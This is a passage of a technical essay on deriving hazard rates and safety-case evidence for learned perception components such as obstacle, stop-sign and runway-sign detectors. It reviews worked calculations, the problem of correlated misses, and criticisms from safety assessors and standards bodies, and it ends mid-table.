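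These figures assume that 0.001 is the miss rate. The earlier detector missed 18% of obstacles, even though only one in a thousand of its accepted "clear" outputs was wrong. At ten obstacles an hour, it would miss 1.8 an hour, rather than the 0.01 that a miss rate of 0.001 would give.

Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, uses human drivers as the benchmark. US roads have about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. Lala assumes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour on a highway in good visibility and 100 in city traffic, at night or in bad weather, which gives tolerable miss rates of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ per decision. A miss rate of 0.001 is about 18,000 times too high for the highway and 180,000 times too high for the city. The comparison overstates the gap by setting the third factor to 1, which treats every miss as a death. It also understates the gap by attributing all human-caused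 deaths to perception, and it may count too few decisions, since Lala thinks difficult driving probably involves a critical one every few seconds.

The third factor is easy to underestimate because it is a conditional probability. Suppose the radar misses 1% of all obstacles but 20% of those the camera misses, because both sensors struggle with small objects in heavy rain. The correct factor is then 0.2, and a developer who used 0.01 would understate the hazard rate 20-fold. Developers can estimate this factor only from obstacles the camera has missed, and a good camera misses few.

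### Hazards of the fallback

The formula leaves out the harm that the fallback can do. A complete hazard rate needs a second term:

fallbacks per hour × chance that a fallback leads to a dangerous state

With one decision per second and a coverage of 0.9, the detector rejects 360 predictions an hour. If each rejection caused a separate slowdown, meeting the SIL 1 limit would require that no more than one slowdown in 36 million be dangerous. Rejections tend to come in runs, for example in a patch of fog, so there will be fewer separate slowdowns, but the term can still be large.

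A stricter threshold reduces the first term and increases the second. Suppose that one slowdown in ten million leads to a dangerous state, such as a truck closing in too fast from behind. At a coverage of 0.99, the vehicle slows down 36 times an hour, which contributes 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour. If uncaught misses contribute another 4 × 10⁻⁶, the total of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ is within the SIL 1 limit. The developer then raises the threshold, which cuts uncaught misses to 1 × 10⁻⁶ but reduces coverage to 0.9. The slowdowns now contribute 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the total rises to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, almost four times the limit.

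Lala lists a rough ride as the only consequence of braking for a false alarm, which is too optimistic for dense traffic. But some fallbacks do reduce only performance. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) simulates vehicles in a convoy. The gap each vehicle must keep depends on how hard the one in front can brake, and so on the grip of the road, which a learned component estimates. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. If the chance of this exceeds one in 100,000, or one in a million when no driver is supervising, the controller substitutes the highest grip the vehicle in front could have.

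This substitution can only lengthen the gap, so it takes up more road space but adds no risk of hitting the vehicle in front. Slowing down for a doubtful image has no comparable guarantee. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a controller that always assumed the highest grip needed an average gap of 14.7 meters, and one that used the estimate whenever its certainty was high enough needed 12.3 meters. A component that supplied a full distribution of possible values reduced the gap to 10.4 meters.

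### A stop-sign recognizer

Kläs and colleagues work out the second factor for their stop-sign component. They take the target as given, assuming that engineers can derive it from a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. The target is that the probability of the component overlooking a stop sign without a warning is at most 0.002, at a confidence level of 99.99%. The calculation starts with a test and adds one term at a time.

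The test uses 100,000 images from German public roads, each with a stop sign. To meet the target on this evidence alone, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs. An exact binomial calculation agrees to within one image. The observed miss rate must therefore be below 0.0015, rather than just below 0.002, because the required confidence level is high.

The next term, s, is the chance that the component operates outside its intended scope. The vehicle may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. As a worst case, Kläs and colleagues count every such situation as a failure. If m is the upper bound on the miss rate from the test, then:

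chance of an unannounced miss ≤ m × (1 − s) + s

They set s to 0.0005, an estimate based on fleet data about where vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed. This leaves 0.0015 for m, or about 106 misses in 100,000 images.

A runtime check can win back some of this margin. The check might be an uncertainty estimate with a threshold, like the one on the obstacle detector, and what matters is the share of misses that it flags. In the example, the check catches 85 of 200 misses. That is 42.5%, but the lower bound at a confidence level of 99.99% is only about 0.30. With d for this lower bound, the formula becomes:

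chance of an unannounced miss ≤ m × (1 − s − d) + s

The test now only has to show that m is at most 0.0021. Strictly, the bound should also include the product m × s × d, but this is negligible, at about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

A similar check can reduce the scope term. Kläs and colleagues assume that driving outside Germany accounts for half of the out-of-scope cases and that satellite positioning detects 99% of these. The check then removes 49.5% of s and relaxes the requirement on m to 0.0025. They recommend more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defense, but consider it questionable to count their effect in the calculation.

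The last term covers label errors. Some test images are mislabeled, so the component may miss a sign without the test counting it. Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst case, that every wrong label hides a miss, and add the label error rate of 0.001 to the miss rate observed in the test. For the test on its own, this cuts the limit from 149 misses to 64.

The table gives the requirement after each step. The miss counts are exact binomial limits for 100,000 images, rounded to within about one miss.

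| Terms included | Required bound | Misses allowed | Bound with label errors | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Plus out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Plus runtime check | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| Plus satellite positioning | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

Label errors use up more of the target than any other item in the table. One wrong label in a thousand uses up half of it. Careful relabeling may well be cheaper than improving the component.

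The credit for the runtime check is probably too high once label errors are included. Correct labels revealed all 200 misses used to measure the check. Kläs and colleagues note that hard-to-label images are also more likely to mislead the component, and the check may do worse on them too. If it caught none of the misses hidden by label errors, the required bound in the third row would fall from 0.0011 to about 0.0007.

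The illustrative numbers are also inconsistent. Kläs and colleagues get their 200 misses by assuming a miss rate of about 0.002 in the same 100,000 images. But 200 misses would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 0.0026, and even the most relaxed requirement in the table allows only 192 misses, so a developer with these results would have failed the test. This does not affect the method, since the developer could measure the check on misses collected elsewhere. To claim the credit of 0.30, however, the developer would then need evidence that those misses are typical.

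### Joint confidence and the floor under the bound

The bounds m and d each hold at a confidence level of 99.99%, so each has a chance of up to 0.01% of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.02%, so the combined result holds only at 99.98%. The developer can restore 99.99% by computing both bounds at 99.995%, which lowers the limit for the test on its own only slightly, from 149 misses to about 146.

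The scope term s is harder to include in this accounting. Kläs and colleagues say that s can't usually come from statistics alone, and that the experts' estimates should be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. At 99.99%, an expert could be wrong in at most one of 10,000 such judgments, and nobody has a track record that could demonstrate this. The label error rate is also an estimate. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) observes that the usual graphical notation for safety cases has a clear syntax but a largely informal meaning, and lists how to combine pieces of evidence, including dependent ones, as an open question. A diagram can therefore place a binomial bound beside an expert's estimate without showing how confident anyone can be that both hold.

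Because of the scope term s, the bound would be 0.0005, a quarter of the target, even if the component never overlooked a sign within its intended scope. Testing could not lower this minimum. Kläs and colleagues let s grow with time because roads and signs change. If s reached 0.0005 after one year and kept growing at the same rate, it would equal the target after four years, and the safety case would expire even with a perfect component.

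Like the video frames of a single obstacle, the 100,000 images may be correlated. If they came in series of 30 per sign, the test would contain about 3,300 different signs. Counting each sign as one sample, the developer would get an upper bound of 0.0028 at 99.99% confidence even with no misses, which is above the target. Meeting the target would take 4,601 signs with no misses. Kläs and colleagues mention correlated data as a threat to such tests, but calculate only the effect of label errors.

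Their result is a probability per sign, and a hazard rate also requires the other two factors. A vehicle that passes five stop signs an hour and just meets the target would run an unnoticed stop sign once every 100 hours if nothing else intervened. The calculation assigns no penalty to the warnings that the runtime check raises, including false ones.

### A runway-sign detector

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from a target for an aircraft system to a requirement for a neural network. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the view ahead, the network checks each image for the sign, and a simple rule combines the results into an alert.

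The pilots are expected to see the sign themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree from an earlier study of the same system allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the network's misses. An average flight encounters two such signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. For two signs in an average flight of four hours, each with a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the conversion formula gives 10⁻⁴ failures per flight hour, a tenth of the limit.

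This target is mild because the pilots stay in control of the aircraft. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar system whose failures have minor effects under that condition. If its output contributed to autonomous control, the system could fall under one of the two strictest levels of development rigor in aviation. The permitted probability of a hazardous failure is 10,000 times lower than that of a minor one.

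The system has 1.2 seconds, or 12 images at roughly ten per second, to recognize a sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 meters during the pilot's assumed three-second reaction time and needs another 20 meters to stop. If the network must detect the sign from 85 meters away, that leaves about 19 meters for recognition, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds.

The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai treats the images as independent trials with the same miss probability p, so the chance of failure follows from the binomial distribution:

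chance of failure = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight or more misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the chance of failure is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. It reaches the target at p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, with 12.4% as the absolute limit.

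The earlier study used a cruder formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 if five detections were enough. By the binomial formula, that combination would fail four times in 10,000, twice Pai's target. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alerts more likely. Pai assumes that nothing else at the airport resembles the sign, and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they account for false detections.

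To decide how much test data is enough, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. For a tolerance ε and a permitted chance δ of exceeding it, the number of independent samples must be at least:

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. These values give 26,393 samples. The inequality holds for any bounded quantity and requires more samples than necessary here. A normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would need about 7,500 for the same tolerance.

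Pai also sets a requirement that is hard to interpret, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per sequence of 12 images. This is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. A sequence with three misses exceeds it, with a ratio of 0.25. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more images in about 11% of sequences, almost all of which would still end in a correct alert. If the limit applies to every sequence, a network that meets the other requirements would fail this one.

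### If the network misses the same sign in every image

The binomial step converts a network failure rate of one in ten images into a system failure rate of one in 20,000 approaches. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the assumption that errors on different images are independent. With that assumption, even a target 10,000 times stricter would require lowering the miss rate per image only from 12.4% to about 3.1%.

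But the 12 images show the same sign, in the same light, within just over a second. Suppose the network misses one sign in a thousand in all 12 images, perhaps because the sign is dirty or the sun is behind it. The system then fails on at least one sign in a thousand, five times the target. The average miss rate can still be 0.1, so the network can still meet the requirement. The table compares this case with others that have the same average.

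| How the misses are distributed | Chance of failure | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% of images for every sign | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| All images of one sign in 1,000, and 9.9% of the rest | 0.00105 | 5.2 |
| Half the images of one sign in 20, and 7.9% of the rest | 0.019 | 97 |
| All images of one sign in ten, and none of the rest | 0.1 | 500 |

The third row is perhaps the most realistic. It assumes only that one sign in 20 is difficult for the network, not that any sign is undetectable, and the result misses the target by a factor of almost 100.

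Pai concedes that the images are correlated, so the independence assumption does not hold. Pai defends using it anyway because the requirements meet the safety target by construction, and because the model only sets requirements, while later verification must use realistic, correlated data. Pai adds that random behavior lies between always being right and failing consistently, so requirements derived from random behavior describe the tolerable worst case.

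The distinction between setting and verifying requirements is sound, but "by construction" holds only for a network whose misses are independent. Every network in the table meets the requirement for single images, yet three of the four violate the safety target. Another of Pai's requirements protects the aircraft, because it directly limits the failure rate per taxi operation. Verifying it at a confidence level of 99.9% would take 34,536 whole approaches without a missing alert. This is only about 30% more than Pai's 26,393 samples, which would also have to come from different approaches to be independent, and the test requires no assumption about how misses cluster. The limit of 0.1 per image is best understood as a design goal for the people training the network.

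### Evidence that misses persist

Detectors in vehicles do fail in runs. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a learned detector responds similarly to very similar inputs, so if it misses an object once, it will probably miss it again a moment later. In one example, a lidar detector misses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black paint absorbs the laser light. Before the misses, the tracking software put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. If the software treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, three in a row reduce that figure to 11%, and it may discard a real car. If it allows for misses that persist, the figure falls only to 87.5%. Assuming independence can therefore cause a hazard in operation as well as an error in the safety case.

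*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same assumption in a calculation that uses all three factors of the conversion formula. It multiplies the frequency of a dangerous situation, the chance that the detector makes a dangerous pattern of errors in that situation, and the chance that this pattern causes a crash. In the example, a vehicle approaches a stopped car. The tracker remembers the car for nine frames after the detector loses it, and interrupted braking becomes dangerous after about five more, so a crash requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

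The lidar detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames of ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames of crowded scenes. The upper bounds on these miss rates are 6.7% and 11.0%. Using those bounds, the binomial formula puts the chance of 14 or more misses at about 0.00001 in ordinary scenes and 0.002 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common the scenes are, the combined chance is about 0.0001 per approach. Nearly 90% of this comes from the crowded scenes, where the observed miss rate was slightly lower but the small sample made the upper bound higher.

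Salay and colleagues conservatively assume that every such pattern ends in a crash and that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every intersection. Their final figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is a probability per frame, so at ten frames a second it amounts to a crash about every 125 hours. The figure is also sensitive to the bound of 11.0%, which comes from a normal approximation that is poor for three misses in 67 frames. An exact bound is about 15%, which raises the chance of the dangerous pattern in crowded scenes from 0.2% to 3.7%.

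They, too, acknowledge that independence fails for unusual cars, which the detector will probably keep missing in all later frames if it misses them once. If the detector could not detect one car in a thousand, the chance of the dangerous pattern would be at least 0.001 per approach, ten times their result.

A developer can avoid assuming that errors are independent by measuring errors for whole sequences. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to combine the uncertainties of successive images of a traffic sign. If three images have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, multiplying them gives 0.001, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Taking the lowest value, 0.05, favors whichever estimate is most overconfident. Taking the highest, 0.2, is cautious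 but gives up the benefit of having several images.

The proposed uncertainty wrapper for the combined verdict considers how many images the series contains, how many of the network's answers agree with the verdict, how certain those answers were, and how many different answers the network gave. It then uses the error rate measured on series with similar features. The method needs many different signs, but the calibration data contained only 392 series, each copied 28 times with different simulated weather and lighting. The copies can show how rain affects a known sign, but they add no new signs. Even a record without errors on 392 signs would show only that the error rate is below about 0.8%, at a confidence level of 95%.

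### Counted errors and later work

Kläs and colleagues, like Pai, derive their figures by counting misses on labeled images that contain a sign, not from calibration. The runtime check in the stop-sign calculation could use model confidence, but only as a ranking. The developer counts how many misses fall below the threshold, which is the diagnostic coverage that Aravantinos and Schlicht recommend, so the scores need not be accurate probabilities. The runway calculation does not use confidence.

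The two calculations complement each other. Kläs and colleagues allow for imperfect labels and unfamiliar conditions, but they take the target as given and don't specify how images combine into an encounter. Pai derives the target and models the encounter, but assumes correct labels, a working camera and familiar conditions. Adding the scope term from the stop-sign example would make the runway system miss its target of 0.0002, because that term alone is 0.0005.

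*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), the closest successor, replaces the single miss rate with one for each situation, such as a rainy night. It weights these rates by how often the situations occur and updates them with data from vehicles in which the component runs without controlling anything. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the possible situations. For example, a miss in weather that is 80% likely to be rain counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

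Herd and colleagues tried this on a current camera-based detector and a large set of driving images. The detector found 65% of the people in the images overall, 65% on clear days, 58% on rainy nights, and 23% in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog figure is based on 22 people, of whom the detector found five. Fog is so rare in the data that the overall figure barely reflects this weakness.

Many of the missed people were probably distant or partly hidden, so these rates don't translate directly into hazards. The estimates for rare situations also depend heavily on the method's prior assumptions. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, but under the default assumptions the estimated detection rate is 33%. Herd and colleagues report high uncertainty alongside that estimate and treat it as a reason for more testing. A developer who passed on only the 33% would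 be crediting the detector with some success in a situation where it had none.

Estimating a separate rate for each situation accounts for one cause of clustered misses, because images from the same fog bank are no longer treated as typical of all driving. But within a situation, the method still treats every detection as an independent trial with the same chance of success. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster under more specific conditions, such as dark clothing at night, and that narrower situations would need more data. If dozens of conditions were combined, most situations would have few or no observations.

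## How safety assessors have challenged the argument

Critics of the argument include Bloomfield and colleagues, who wrote their report at Adelard, a London consultancy that specializes in safety cases. Jens Braband, who works for the manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Hendrik Schäbe, a principal assessor at the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland, have also objected to it. Other criticism comes from researchers and from auditors who publish guidance.

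These assessors all criticize a type of argument. None of their documents describes an assessor rejecting a particular product because its developer derived the hazard rate from calibrated confidence. Such rejections may still have happened, since assessors usually report to the manufacturer, not the public.

### Why a threshold makes a poor requirement

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a developer can't use a confidence threshold as a requirement for a learned component, because confidence values are not precisely calibrated and the same threshold can mean different things for different models. They say the requirements should instead state a maximum remaining error rate and a minimum remaining accuracy rate. The developer then has to look for a threshold that meets both each time the model is trained or retrained.

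Bloomfield and colleagues cite experiments by Henne and colleagues, in which the confidence that a network had learned to output was usually lower than that of an ensemble of networks. With a suitable threshold for each, the two methods still achieved fairly similar combinations of remaining error and remaining accuracy on all the datasets. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of 0.7 for learned confidence and 0.9 for the ensemble. A threshold of 0.9 for both would reject more of the correct predictions made with learned confidence, while 0.7 for both would let through more of the ensemble's errors.

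Retraining can shift the scores of a single detector in the same way, and a supplier could also shift them on purpose. For example, temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.3 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.9993. The vehicle could then meet a threshold of 0.999 while acting on predictions that used to score 0.9, even though no prediction had become more accurate.

A defender of the argument can reply that the requirement should also include calibration, so that 0.999 means the same for every model, which would rule out the supplier's trick. But checking calibration near 0.999 takes more labeled data than counting the errors above the threshold, and a developer who has counted the errors can state the error rate directly. It makes more sense to treat the threshold as a setting, recorded in the safety case for each version of the detector, and keep the required error rate the same.

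The remaining error rate is too coarse to use as a hazard rate because it includes false alarms. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against equating these rates with recall, the share of obstacles that the detector finds. The requirement for the obstacle detector should limit missed obstacles.

They do think requirements of this kind are feasible. On German traffic signs, some methods kept the remaining accuracy rate above 80% with a remaining error rate below 0.1%. They add that such results would still need significant improvement.

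Both measures assume a safe fallback. In the project's workshops, experts looked for weaknesses in the argument templates. One they identified was that a person who reviews a machine's decision may be swayed by it. The suggested remedies were thorough training, additional checks and clear indicators. A developer whose fallback is to hand over to a driver would have to address this weakness too.

### A share of the failure budget

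Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many learned models are statistical models, like a line fitted to points. Such a model will sometimes be wrong even if the hardware and the code work perfectly. They conclude that its errors must count toward the system's limit on dangerous random failures.

Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. In each group the measurement follows a normal distribution. The system answers "right" if the measurement exceeds a cutoff z. Suppose the dangerous error is to call a left object "right". If the left group has mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of this error for a left object is:

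α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The system has to estimate m and σ from a sample, so the calculation uses pessimistic bounds for both. If each bound has a probability γ of being wrong, the model accounts for α + 2γ of the allowed failure probability. For a function that acts on demand, SIL 1 allows a failure probability of 0.1. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of this to the hardware and half to the model, then set α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125 so that α + 2γ equals the model's 0.05.

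The same division for SIL 4, with a limit of 0.0001, would leave 0.000025 for α. The cutoff would have to be 4.06 standard deviations above the mean, where the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Under a distribution with somewhat heavier tails (Student's t with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), the error probability would be about 0.00054, more than 20 times the allowance. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because in practice the developer would have to justify assuming a normal distribution.

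They therefore want the developer to disclose the model to the assessor, who checks it against established theory and equivalent models. The developer must also show that the training data represent the conditions of use, and have a way to detect outliers. As a warning, they reproduce four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Their usual summary statistics agree to at least two decimals, but one dataset follows a curve and another contains an outlier that distorts the fitted line. Average calibration error is also a summary statistic and can hide similar differences.

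Disclosure is useful because an assessor who can see the training procedure and the data can check whether test images were used in training. A developer might still object that an assessor learns little from the weights of a large neural network. Braband and Schäbe partly agree, writing that more flexible models are harder to analyze, and they suggest restricting critical systems to simpler types of model.

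The alternative to analyzing the model is a record of use without failures. Braband and Schäbe put the minimum at 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, and say such records are hard to accumulate. The SIL 4 figure matches the zero-failure rule for that level's upper limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. For SIL 1, the same rule would give only 3 × 10⁵ hours, a tenth of their figure.

A large fleet would accumulate these hours faster. Ten thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would reach 3 × 10⁶ hours in 30 days and 3 × 10⁸ hours in a little over eight years. But the detector would have to remain unchanged for all that time, and someone would have to notice every dangerous failure, including missed obstacles that the vehicle avoided by luck.

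Braband and Schäbe also criticize an attempt to give AI its own failure rate. In 2019, a speaker at a conference of the German standards organization DKE proposed λ_AI, a quantity similar to a hazard rate. Braband and Schäbe complain that it came without a concise definition, a complaint they repeated in 2022.

The concept of λ_AI can be repaired by defining it as the number of dangerous wrong outputs per hour for a given version of the detector, with a given threshold, in a given operating domain. This rate would change with the roads and the weather, but hardware failure rates also depend on conditions such as temperature. The developer would still have to measure λ_AI, because a calibration score doesn't include the number of decisions per hour or identify which errors are dangerous.

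Braband and Schäbe proposed a deliberately simple problem: classify points on a plane into two groups and justify the result under a recognized safety standard. They argue that if nobody can do this under assumptions that can be checked in practice, at least some types of AI are unsuitable for safety functions. Siemens Mobility held a student competition on such a problem in 2021, with a target of one dangerous misclassification in a thousand. The conditions were ideal, with correct labels, independent points and perfectly separable groups. None of the 32 entries gave a theoretical argument that met the target, and more than half performed worse on new data than their teams had estimated.

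A team could still have met the target at 95% confidence by labeling about 3,000 more points and finding no errors among them. The result is more worrying for developers who hope to use theory instead of counting errors.

Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid an extensive assessment. Either the AI has no critical task, or a simpler conventional system with the required SIL checks every dangerous decision and blocks it if necessary. For the obstacle detector, that could be a radar that brakes for anything in the vehicle's path. The vehicle's safety would then depend on the radar, so the developer would no longer need a hazard rate for the camera.

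### Whether deterministic software can have a failure probability

Traditional safety engineering assigns failure rates to hardware, which fails at random, but not to software, which fails systematically. On this view, a trained network is software, so the concept of a failure probability does not apply to it.

Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, support both sides. They write that AI should receive part of the failure budget because it is not deterministic and makes decisions with certain probabilities. But they also point out that an input that caused an error in validation will cause it again in operation, and that similar inputs probably will too, which could be called a systematic error. The second description is more accurate for the networks they discuss, which no longer change after training.

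Braband and Schäbe ask whether an operator may put a system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain inputs. The operator could exclude those inputs and similar ones, or insist on error-free validation, but errors may still appear later, in trials or in operation. Braband and Schäbe conclude that some errors, and therefore some hazard rate, may have to be tolerated.

A good answer to the objection to failure probabilities is that the software is deterministic but its inputs arrive at random. A trained detector is wrong on a fixed set of images, and its failure probability is the chance that the next image from the road belongs to that set. If such images make up 0.01% of the images it receives in summer and 0.3% in winter, the same software has a failure probability of 0.0001 in summer and 0.003 in winter. Anyone who argues from calibration already accepts this, because the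 claim that "999 in a thousand are right" is about a stream of images.

But this doesn't make software failures behave like hardware failures. DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), from the testing organization of Germany's statutory accident insurance, notes that safety functions in industrial machines often have two redundant channels, so that one still works if the other fails. If two hardware channels each fail independently with probability 0.001, both fail with probability 0.000001. But two copies of the same detector that receive the same image make the same errors, so if each is wrong with probability 0.001, both are wrong with probability 0.001. The second copy protects against a broken processor but not against the network's errors.

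The probability also holds only if nobody deliberately chooses the inputs. Someone who knows one image that the detector gets wrong can show it to every passing vehicle, which makes the average failure rate on ordinary roads irrelevant. A developer can therefore take the network's share from the random-failure budget, as Braband and Schäbe propose, but must not apply the usual hardware formulas to it.

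### What guidance for assessors asks about uncertainty

DGUV Test's first principle is to prefer conventional technology if it can do the job, though it adds that this reflects the current state of the art and may have to change. The principle matters more for a machine that must stop when someone opens a door than for recognizing pedestrians in traffic, where a conventional alternative may not exist. DGUV Test doesn't discuss calibration or uncertainty estimates.

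Two further principles affect the argument more directly. AI that only assists a person cannot be rated as a safety function. If a driver is responsible for braking and the obstacle detector only helps, the safety case can't credit the detector with preventing collisions. Manufacturers must also not suggest more safety than technical measures guarantee. A display that tells the driver the road is "99.9% clear" could do this if the figure is an unverified model confidence.

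The most detailed questions about uncertainty come from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, provide a catalog for developers and assessors, first published in German in 2021. It treats uncertainty estimation as a separate risk area and warns that neural networks often report high confidence even when they are blatantly wrong. The developer has to:

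- decide whether the application needs an uncertainty estimate, and justify leaving it out
- choose at least one measure of its quality, with target intervals, and justify the choice
- test the estimate on data used neither for training nor for calibration
- trigger the fallback on purpose in real-world tests

The catalog also suggests naming groups of inputs for which the quality of the estimate should stay constant. In one example, a person-detection system is overconfident about people in bright clothing but still meets its overall quality target. If the developer names such groups, the test data must allow each group to be checked separately.

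A developer who had answered all these questions would have a much better safety case than one who only reported a threshold. But the developer sets the target for the quality measure, and ECE is among the recommended measures. With a threshold of 0.999 and a coverage of 0.8, an ECE target of 0.02, which might look demanding, would allow an accepted error rate of up to 0.026, 26 times the rate that the threshold suggests. The developer can also miss the target, provided the documentation records the deviation, and the remaining risk then goes into an overall assessment. An assessor therefore has to check both whether the target is strict enough for the claimed hazard rate and whether the detector meets it.

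TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, relies more on statistical tests of performance. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit catalog that the company developed with researchers in Linz and Hagenberg. The catalog requires a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test against those requirements on independent samples from the domain. The definition must include the sampling method so that a third party can repeat the test.

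Software that detects scratches on painted metal parts illustrates how the sampling method affects measured accuracy. If 80% of the parts are blue and the rest are red, the software can score 80% on a simple random sample while getting every red part wrong. To score 80% on a sample with equal numbers of both colors, it must get at least 60% of the red parts right.

In a second example, the required accuracy is 90%, and the software is right on 94% of the test samples. With 100 samples this is not enough, because software with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least as well 11.7% of the time. With 200 samples the figure falls to 3.2%, below the usual limit of 5%. If the auditors test several requirements on the same data, they have to correct for the greater chance of passing one by luck.

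The catalog calls for a suitable method of estimating uncertainty, an empirical evaluation of that method, and a fallback for predictions with high uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues describe evaluating the uncertainty estimates by how well they select which predictions to accept, or by how well they separate correct predictions from wrong ones and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. These tests measure how well the estimates rank cases, so estimates can pass them without being calibrated.

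Schweighofer and colleagues have audited several AI systems in production and list common problems without naming the products. These include poorly defined domains, missing checks for distribution shift, and data leakage, where a model is helped in testing by information it should not have. As an example of leakage, they describe a published pneumonia detector whose developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. X-rays of the same patient ended up in both the training and the validation data, and the network learned to recognize patients. A later version that kept each patient's images together performed worse. Splitting video frames of one obstacle between training and validation data would likewise make the obstacle detector's confidence look better calibrated than it is.

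Schweighofer and colleagues write in their catalog that the strictness of the statistical test should depend on the residual risk the developers are willing to bear. This is questionable for a safety case. With an obstacle detector, pedestrians bear much of that risk, so the assessor should have a say in how strict the test is.

Certification has also been limited in scope. The first version of the catalog, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), aimed at low-risk applications and described certification as still some time away for some high-risk areas, such as fully autonomous robots in workspaces shared with people. According to its website, TÜV AUSTRIA currently certifies only models trained on labeled examples (supervised learning), which would include the obstacle detector.

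### What standards leave to the developer

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a structured safety case. Braband and Schäbe object that it specifies what developers should argue but not how. They quote the preface of the 2019 draft, which says that conformance doesn't guarantee a safe automated vehicle. They made the same criticism of the 2020 edition. A defender can answer that a standard for many kinds of vehicle can't prescribe one calculation for all of them. Without a prescribed method, developers are free to choose their own, but a developer who derives a hazard rate from calibrated confidence has to justify the method as well as the number.

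Cheng and colleagues describe a similar gap in an early edition of ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limited performance of functions such as perception. The edition gives a high-level method for safety assurance but leaves the implementation and evidence open to interpretation.

IEC 61508 is stricter, but experts disagree about its meaning. The 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Lundteigen reads the edition as excluding AI from safety functions. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly, since it concerns AI that corrects faults in the control system. In their view, AI that performs the control function itself would be a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault. They still expect such AI to behave predictably in a statistical sense. The draft third edition should reduce the disagreement because it explicitly covers some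 AI software.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and their test data to be representative. When Schweighofer and colleagues published their paper in September 2025, the European standards meant to specify these duties were unfinished. No detailed procedure existed for assessing conformity, and "representative" had no exact definition for complex data such as images. Schweighofer and colleagues propose drawing independent random samples according to the definition of the application domain. This interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on a written description of the domain, which readers may understand differently.

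### Combining numbers with qualitative arguments

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Herd, researchers at Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems, conclude that a robust safety case needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative arguments. They use a four-level scale of uncertainty, which the table applies to the obstacle detector.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
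|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a single case | The detector misses one obstacle in a thousand, and nobody knows which |
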